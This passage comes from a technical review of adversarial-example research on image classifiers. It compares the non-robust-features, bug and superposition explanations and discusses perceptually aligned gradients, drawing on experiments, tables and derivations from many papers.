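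Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns, called "adversarial squares". Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a simple linear rule can tell black from white even after an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing the pixels by 0.01 then flipped its predictions on nearly every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The fragility came from forcing the network to memorize the wrong labels, a fault that better training can fix.

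He also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. Given any robust feature on any dataset, one can define a second feature that agrees with it on every real image but gives the opposite answer on the slightly altered images an attacker could reach. This second feature is useful and non-robust by definition. The definition is therefore uninformative about a particular dataset until someone specifies which functions a network is likely to learn.

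Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features explain all adversarial examples, only that adversarial examples would not disappear once researchers had fixed the bugs. They also said the new dataset supported their account because it fit the trend in their comparison of five architectures: its adversarial examples barely transferred between models, and models trained on it learned almost nothing. The reply fairly describes what the experiments showed, but the wording of the original abstract suggested the stronger claim.

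### Could the networks have learned from something else?

Robust features can leak into the perturbations in the random-target dataset, and Goh (2019) estimated how much in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Goh took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be verified exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on the random-target CIFAR-10 set using only those features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing gives 10% and the CIFAR-10 network had scored 63.3%, so the ten features recover about a quarter of that network's gain over chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet.

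This is a lower bound on the leaked information that a learner could use, because robust features from a deep network might recover more. It doesn't measure how much of that information the original network did use. On the deterministic set, the same procedure gave 6.81%, below chance, as expected when the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh found no leakage there and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the original result on that set.

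Wallace (2019) raised a broader objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* by getting a network to learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a network that recognizes handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on the labelled clothes then recognized 91.04% of real digits. Wallace explains these results as distillation, in which the first network's labels carry information about what it has learned and the second network recovers some of it.

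Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment can be described as distillation, but that this doesn't compete with their explanation, because distilling a network that relied on useless patterns would not produce one that recognizes new images. They also point to Nakkiran's dataset, where the second network learns nothing useful even though every label agrees with the first network's prediction. In the deterministic design, the labels follow a fixed rule, so information about the first network can enter only through the pixels, which is another reason to doubt that labels explain everything.

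There is also a theoretical explanation for why ordinary training would favor non-robust features when robust ones are available. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyze artificial data in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained on this data by gradient descent learns mainly the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The proof assumes that the data contain both kinds of feature, so evidence that photographs do too still has to come from experiments.

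### Are the patterns useful outside supervised training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks trained by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. They tested three self-supervised methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of a picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

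The researchers followed Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to rebuild CIFAR-10 twice, once from a robust model's representations and once from a standard model's. They used each method to train a network on each version, added a linear classifier on top, and tested the combined model on ordinary images. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved after training on the original photographs. A score of 1 means the rebuilt images were as useful for training as the originals.

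Their overall score is the worst result across the three self-supervised methods and supervised training. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' own results, which used supervised training, the two were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. The gap was also large on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With diffusion training, robust features scored 0.861 and non-robust features 0.141, compared with 0.880 and 0.645 under supervised training.

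Similarly, adversarial examples transferred easily between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network that both used ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

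The comparison to backdoors overstates the similarity. A planted pattern is absent from unaltered photographs, whereas non-robust features help a classifier label them. Features can be useful in this way and still give poor results under self-supervision, because the three methods build their representations without labels, so their training does not particularly favor keeping a faint pattern that correlates with a class. The study is evidence against the assumption that any good learner would pick up these features, and it suggests that attack transfer requires a similar training objective as well as similar data.

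### Measuring individual adversarial examples

The 2019 experiments tested whole datasets, whereas Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to classify adversarial examples one at a time. They call an example an "adversarial bug" only if it fools a network without adding or removing predictive patterns, and they look for bugs by checking whether sibling networks respond to the change.

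For each network under attack, they train four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights, and average the four outputs into $\tilde f$. They then compare $\tilde f$ on the original image and on the attacked one, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The final measure is

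$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the average distance between two unmodified images, one from the original class and one from the class the attacker chose. Suppose an attack makes a network call a dog a frog. A value near 1 means that the sibling networks see as much difference between the two versions as between an ordinary dog and an ordinary frog, so the attack has probably changed features of the data. A value near 0 means that the siblings hardly react, and the attack has found a quirk of the one network.

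This reasoning assumes that networks trained from different starting points end up using the same predictive features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for architectures or datasets where results vary a lot between training runs. The measure would also count a flaw shared by all five networks as a feature of the data.

Two checks support this claim, both using Nakkiran's non-transferring attack as the example of low values. The first repeated the relabelling experiments. A new network trained on ordinary PGD examples scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for non-transferring examples.

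The second check uses augmentation, the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes that engineers apply to training images so that a network learns to ignore them. A network should recognize real features despite such changes. Crawford and colleagues attacked test images with a budget of 16/255 and then applied the training augmentations. The network still gave ordinary PGD examples the attacker's target label 95.1% of the time and returned to the original label 4.5% of the time. For the non-transferring examples, the figures were 3.9% and 85.7%. Nakkiran's attack probably exaggerates this difference because it reinforces the original class in the other networks, so an accidental bug found by ordinary PGD might not revert as reliably.

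### How the mix changes with the attacker's budget

Crawford and colleagues ran 100-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and used the measure to examine the successful ones. In the table, an attack counts as bug-like if $JS_\Delta$ is below 0.10.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Bug-like share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
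| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the standard network are bug-like when the budget is very small, but almost none are at the common budget of 8/255. For the adversarially trained network, the bug-like share doesn't fall to a few percent until the budget is about four times as large, because that network's features are harder to reverse. The trend was similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

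The table describes what PGD tends to produce, so the 0.2% is not the share of vulnerability that bugs cause at 8/255. Every change allowed under a budget of 1/255 is also allowed under 8/255, so the bugs are still there. But PGD keeps raising the target's score after it has fooled the network, and with a larger budget it ends up changing features. A different search gives a very different mix. Nakkiran's attack also had a budget of 8/255, and it found a non-transferring example in 98.6% of its attempts.

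The result also depends on the cutoff. At 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on the standard network fall below 0.10, but only 23.1% fall below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the two types lie on a continuous spectrum.

Better evidence for the distinction comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that affects one type more than the other. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Against attacks of size 1/255, a SAM-trained network kept 79.1% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the standard one, and the bug-like share of successful attacks fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. The researchers then measured the smallest change that alters the features a network uses, taking the direction of attack from the sibling networks. That change had an average L2 length of 0.38 for both the standard and the SAM-trained network, and 1.61 for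 the adversarially trained one. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs without making the features less fragile.

### Why robustified data give limited protection

The robustness that Ilyas and colleagues obtained by training on robustified images appears weaker in later tests. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment using AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. One supervised network trained on robustified images kept 12.37% accuracy, while a contrastive network trained on a different robustified set kept only 0.23%. They infer that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust and that some of the vulnerability must lie in the model, though they found that the choice of augmentation can change the results considerably.

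Crawford and colleagues found the same shortfall. At a budget of 3/255, adversarial training gave 83.2% accuracy under attack, and standard training on robustified images gave 42.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 61.6% and 2.0%. If bugs explained the gap, most successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images should have been bug-like, but only 9.6% were at 8/255. The attacker was again changing predictive features, at budgets similar to those that work on standard networks.

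To see which features the network had learned, the researchers used it to rebuild the dataset again. As with a standard model, the new images still looked mostly like the pictures they started from and did not resemble their assigned class. Non-robust features had therefore returned, even though the training images came from a robust model.

Crawford and colleagues explain this by arguing that a robust feature can be made up of many useful non-robust ones. A robust model might respond to a dog's outline by combining many small cues, so that no single cue decides the answer. The rebuilt image will contain those cues, but a new network can rely on just a few of them, because the dataset doesn't determine how a network combines them. If that is right, the robustified dataset never fully separated robust features from non-robust ones, and its failure at larger budgets doesn't prove that some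 further weakness remains even when the features are robust.

### Errors on unmodified photographs

Non-robust features might also cause mistakes when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and robust models on the 50,000 unmodified validation images of ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 of each kind, both models were right on 66.14% of the images and both were wrong on 19.57%. Only the standard model was right on 10.00%, and only the robust model on 4.28%. Across 17 robust models, the share that only the robust model got right ranged from about 3% to 5%.

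Zhang and colleagues call these images "jammed" and argue that non-robust patterns mislead the standard model on them. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard model's accuracy on jammed images rose from zero to 31.8%. On the images that only the standard model had classified correctly, stronger filtering cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%.

Selection accounts for some of this. The researchers chose the jammed images because the standard model got them wrong, so altering them could raise its score but not lower it. Any two differently trained models will also disagree on some images, so we can't tell how much of the 4.28% is specific to robustness without knowing how often pairs of standard models disagree.

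The other experiments suggest that jamming depends heavily on the particular model and picture. Trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones. The jammed sets for different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images. When the researchers moved the fine detail of a jammed image onto an image that both models had classified correctly, the standard model repeated the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. That rate should have been higher if the fine detail contained a pattern that signals a class such as "frog" on any image.

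None of this contradicts the theory, because a feature that agrees with the label on average can still be wrong for some images. But the low overlap and the failed transplants make jammed images look more like bugs than the researchers' term "antagonistic" implies.

### What "bug" and "feature" can mean here

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "feature". Ilyas and colleagues count any pattern that predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues look for patterns that sibling networks also use, and Li and colleagues want the patterns to be useful under other training methods as well. The perturbations that ordinary PGD produces at 8/255 mostly meet the first two criteria but do badly on the third. A pattern could also be a real feature of the data but be fragile because of the network, for instance because the network stores too many features in too few dimensions,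 as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes.

Nakkiran's examples refute the claim that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features, whichever definition is used. No single percentage can measure the share due to these features, because an attacker can often cause the same error by exploiting either a bug or a feature. It is easier to estimate how vulnerable a network would remain if one of the two were removed. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, altering the features of a standard CIFAR-10 network took an average L-infinity change of 0.013, or a little over 3/255, and SAM did not raise that figure. Even a network with no bugs would therefore remain easy to fool within the usual budget of 8/255, unless its training also changed which features it relies on.

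## Does vulnerability come from storing many features in few dimensions?

The theory of non-robust features describes patterns in the data but not how a network represents them. A second explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so changing one feature interferes with how the network detects others.

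### Superposition and interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input that a network represents by a direction in the space of its activations. This use of the word is broader than in the previous sections because the property need not predict a label. A layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. At most $m$ directions can be at right angles to each other in $m$ dimensions, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore store far more than $m$ features if their directions overlap slightly.

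Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Sparse features can share dimensions with little error because they seldom occur together.

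The cost of sharing is interference. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength, so that the activation vector is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives the reading

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the value the network should read, and the sum is interference from every other feature whose direction is not at right angles to $v_j$.

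Suppose three features are stored as unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, and read out linearly. The product $v_j^\top v_i$ of any two directions is then $-\tfrac12$. If the second and third features each fall by 1, the reading of the first rises by $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, though the first feature has not changed. The activation vector is the same as if the first feature had risen by 1, so later layers compute the same output in both cases.

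An attacker with an L2 budget does best by raising the first feature and lowering each of the others by half as much. This moves the reading by $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22, times the length of the change, compared with 1 if the features did not overlap. For $k$ evenly spread directions in $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{k/m}$, which reaches 10 at a hundred features per dimension. A random change of the same length typically moves the reading by only $1/\sqrt m$ times its length, however many features the layer holds. Superposition can therefore be harmless under ordinary noise and still give an attacker a large advantage. Real networks also use nonlinear steps to filter out small amounts of interference, but an attacker can coordinate many small changes so that their sum gets through.

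### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody has a list of the features, so researchers estimate one with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the form that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, it computes

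$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $z$ is longer than $h$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry. Training minimizes $\|h-h'\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Another common version simply keeps a fixed number of the largest entries.

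The dictionary is an estimate that depends on the autoencoder's training settings. For example, a larger dictionary can split one feature into several when the penalty is weak, so feature counts are mainly useful for comparing networks under the same settings.

### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Elhage and colleagues had already linked interference to adversarial attacks in toy models. In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis extended the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. In these networks, the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 is approximately the number of features stored per dimension.

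The first experiment varied superposition and measured robustness. The researchers trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, since sparser data leads to more superposition, and attacked each with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks derived directly from the network's weights. But vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

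The second experiment tested the reverse effect, that of adversarial training on superposition. Adversarially trained toy networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones trained on equally sparse data. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, which again suggests that the number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain robustness.

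Gorton and Lewis studied real networks by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 classifiers, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. But robust training may make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

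They also counted active dictionary entries for 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 entries and PGD examples 351. That fits an attack that disturbs many features at once. But the dictionary was built for ordinary images, so representing any unusual input might take more entries. Examples from the one-step attack also activated only 128.

### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

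In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026, first appeared October 2025) built a task where the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

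For this linear network, the best L2 attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. It holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, and PGD follows gradients.

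Removing the compression is a better test. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and the researchers report that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

The same setup may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features the same way up to a rotation, the same perturbations are optimal for both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to occur together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The share rose to 33% when inputs occurred together in pairs, and to 98% when one overall pattern governed all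 the classes.

They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used only the class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes, and compared these predictions with the effects of PGD perturbations. For example, an attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

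| Dimensions for the 10 classes | Accuracy without attack | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Part of the high correlation at the top of the table is unavoidable, because an attack has few directions to choose from in a two-dimensional layer. The bottom row is more relevant to ordinary classifiers. Most CIFAR-10 networks have far more dimensions than classes in their last hidden layer, and they are still easy to fool. Overlap between class directions therefore can't be the main cause of their vulnerability, although overlap between other features in earlier layers still could be.

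Crowding may be more common than the size of a layer suggests. An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 transformers without a narrow layer. As they increased weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the activations effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

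### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction in December 2025 with a measure that works on real networks. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

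$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one entry has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

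The researchers applied PGD adversarial training at several strengths to simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of various widths. The tasks came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The prediction failed. Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on two-class problems, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class problems.

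The effect of adversarial training depended on network capacity as well as task difficulty. Single-hidden-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gain disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when the task already strains that capacity.

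This is strong evidence against a universal reduction, but weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability. The researchers report changes relative to a standard network, and a wide layer can double its effective features and still have a neuron for each. The measure also counts features without showing how their directions are arranged, which mattered in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks. In several three-class tasks, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them, which fits neither regime. The two studies' ResNet-18 results may be compatible, since ImageNet's 1,000-class task is much more demanding than CIFAR-10's ten-class task, but the studies used different measures, so this is only a guess.

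### Which features disappear?

Adversarial training might reduce superposition by removing non-robust features, which would connect the two explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in Gorton and Lewis's toy model by planting robust and non-robust features in the data. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were faint, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 faint features and no others at all four levels of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

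The setup makes this outcome hard to avoid. The attacker could move each input by up to 10% of the average input length, which depends mostly on the strong features. At 90% sparsity that limit is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a faint feature can take. The attacker can therefore drown out any faint feature, and the network can stop representing it with little increase in reconstruction error. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here only means faint. The experiment shows how the two explanations could connect, but not that they do in a classifier trained on photographs.

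### Simpler representations, but not always smaller circuits

If adversarial training makes representations simpler, it might also make a network's computations easier to trace. A second paper from September 2026, Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained copies of the model further on the same billion tokens of text, either in the ordinary way or with a ten-step PGD attack on the vectors that represent the words. The models were tested on completing sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, where the right answer is the other name. Both models in the main comparison still got more than 99% of these sentences right.

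Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard model's. On the test sentences, 1,196 dictionary entries were active for the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 for the standard model. The robust model's activations also varied along fewer directions, so the lower error alone does not show that its features overlap less.

Elimadi then looked for circuits, which are subsets of the connections between a model's components that can reproduce a behavior when the remaining connections carry values from a misleading sentence. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behavior it recovers. The table gives the number of connections, out of 32,491, in the smallest circuit tried that reached each level of faithfulness.

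| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's simpler representations did not give it a smaller circuit at every level. The standard model appears to do most of the task with a small core and the rest with thousands of small contributions, which the robust model largely lacks. The circuit sizes tested roughly doubled at each step, so the ratios are approximate. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four robust models that met Elimadi's criteria and for another pair trained on different text. The evidence still comes from one small model and one task on which the standard and robust versions performed equally well.

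### Rival explanations or different parts of one?

The patterns a network uses and the way it stores them can each cause vulnerability without the other. The two-Gaussian classifier discussed earlier has two features in two dimensions, so nothing interferes, but an attacker can still fool it by changing the fragile coordinate. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every input is sound evidence for its class, and the network becomes vulnerable only when it has to compress the classes. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature may be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

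The relabelling experiments showed that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that predict the class, which limits how much interference alone can explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine features that are useful in themselves and also happen to interfere, but they did not test this. Their explanation would require features that share dimensions to be related in the data as well. Stevinson and colleagues found something similar for whole classes. Transformers trained from different starting weights arranged their class directions in similar ways, with cats relatively close to dogs.

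Shared arrangements also make it harder to distinguish bugs from features. Crawford and colleagues classified an attack as changing a real feature if sibling networks responded to it too. But in the artificial task where 98% of attacks transferred, siblings would also respond to attacks that exploit only overlap. Separating the two causes in a real classifier would require changing how much its features overlap without changing the data or the training goal. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, and Stevinson and colleagues' narrow layer controls only the class directions at the end of the network.

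## Why do the gradients of robust models look meaningful to people?

Training a network against attacks visibly changes its input gradient. Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to this in 2018. They proposed that people ignore changes as small as the ones used in adversarial training, and that the training therefore gives a network an invariance that human vision already has. The L-infinity budgets in their experiments were only 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a little over 1/255 on Restricted ImageNet.

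This explains why a robust network's gradient should contain less of what people ignore, but not why the rest of the gradient should follow edges and shapes. An image can change by far more than the perturbation budget in ways that mean nothing to a person. In the two-Gaussian model, robust training turns the gradient toward the line between the class means, but deep networks need a separate explanation.

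### Three effects that share a name

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes three effects that the term "perceptually aligned gradients" has come to cover. First, the gradient itself is readable and highlights the parts of a picture that matter for its class. Second, following the gradient for many steps gradually brings out features of the chosen class in the image, so a classifier can be used to generate pictures. Third, SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image, produces a sharper map than a single gradient.

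SmoothGrad belongs here because randomized smoothing replaces a network $f$ with its average over Gaussian noise $\eta$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\eta)],\qquad \nabla\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\eta)].$$

A SmoothGrad map is therefore the gradient of a smoothed network.

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise and smoothed it with $\sigma=0.5$. They then ran PGD to raise the score of a randomly chosen class, averaging the gradients of 20 noisy copies at each step. The L2 budget was 40, which for a 224-by-224 image amounts to changing every color value by about 26 on the 0-to-255 scale. Recognizable parts of the target class appeared with the smoothed network, whereas the image only became grainier with a standard one. At $\sigma=1.0$, PGD tended to produce a single object, while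 at $\sigma=0.25$ it scattered fragments of the object across the picture. The evidence was again images that the researchers judged by eye.

A network doesn't need much robustness to show these effects. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of L-infinity budgets and measured their accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

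| Training budget | Unmodified | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even the network trained at 1/255 had gradients that followed the image, though it lost no accuracy on unmodified images and resisted almost no attacks at the usual budget. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks with a budget of 32/255 made images of cats resemble dogs and images of frogs resemble deer.

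Aggarwal and colleagues also measured the benefit on a specific task. They trained ResNet-50s to name bird species, then used heat maps from the networks to draw a box around each bird, although the training data contained no boxes. The standard network's box overlapped well enough with the correct one in 60.4% of images. The smallest of three adversarial training budgets raised this to 77.9%, while a budget four times as large raised it to only 69.9% and lowered accuracy in naming the species by nearly nine points. In a second task, networks trained on photographed house numbers had to read handwritten digits without further training. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 54.0% to as much as 77.3%, but training with random noise raised it to as much as 74.7%, so most of the gain did not require adversarial training.

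### The off-manifold explanation

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, but most combinations of values look like static. Srinivas and colleagues start from the common assumption that realistic pictures occupy a thin, curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the *data manifold*. Close to a given picture $x$, the surface is nearly flat, and the flat space that touches it at $x$ is called the tangent space. A small step within the tangent space gives another plausible picture, while a step at right angles to it leaves the manifold and adds something that looks like noise.

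Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the tangent space, $P_x^\perp$ the projection onto the directions at right angles to it, and $u$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A network's output $f$ for one class has *relative off-manifold robustness* of degree $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P_x^\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho.$$

The left side compares the output's response to the off-manifold part of the noise with its response to all of the noise. The network has *on-manifold gradient alignment* of degree $\rho$ if

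$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho,$$

where the left side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. Smaller values of $\rho$ are better in both definitions.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios become equal as $\sigma$ approaches zero. For very small noise, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $f(x+u)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^\top u$. The average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ for the full noise and $\sigma^2\|P_x^\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2$ for its off-manifold part. Dividing the off-manifold average by the full one cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second ratio. If a gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 perpendicular to it, both ratios equal $1/(9+1)=0.1$ in this limit.

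The theorem is close to a restatement, because both ratios describe the same gradient. It is harder to explain why robust training, which penalizes sensitivity in every direction, should make a network ignore off-manifold directions in particular. Srinivas and colleagues consider training that adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. To tell cats from dogs, the network has to respond to changes along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold part reduces accuracy. Shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't reduce accuracy on real images, so training can shrink it much further.

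The argument is exact for a linear model with weight decay. If the training images lie in a flat subspace, so do the model's weights, which are also its gradient. For deep networks, the researchers acknowledge that the argument is informal and that they can't prove it rigorously.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still carry little information about the class, because changes to the background also produce plausible pictures. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a *signal* and a *distractor*. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the rest, the distractor, statistically independent of the label. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

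They then ask what the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier would look like. This is an ideal classifier that knows the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of every class for every image. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j).$$

Every term on the right points along the data manifold. In the distractor pixels, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$ is the same vector $d$ for every class. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the right side becomes $d-d=0$ there. The ideal gradient is therefore zero in those pixels and depends only on the signal.

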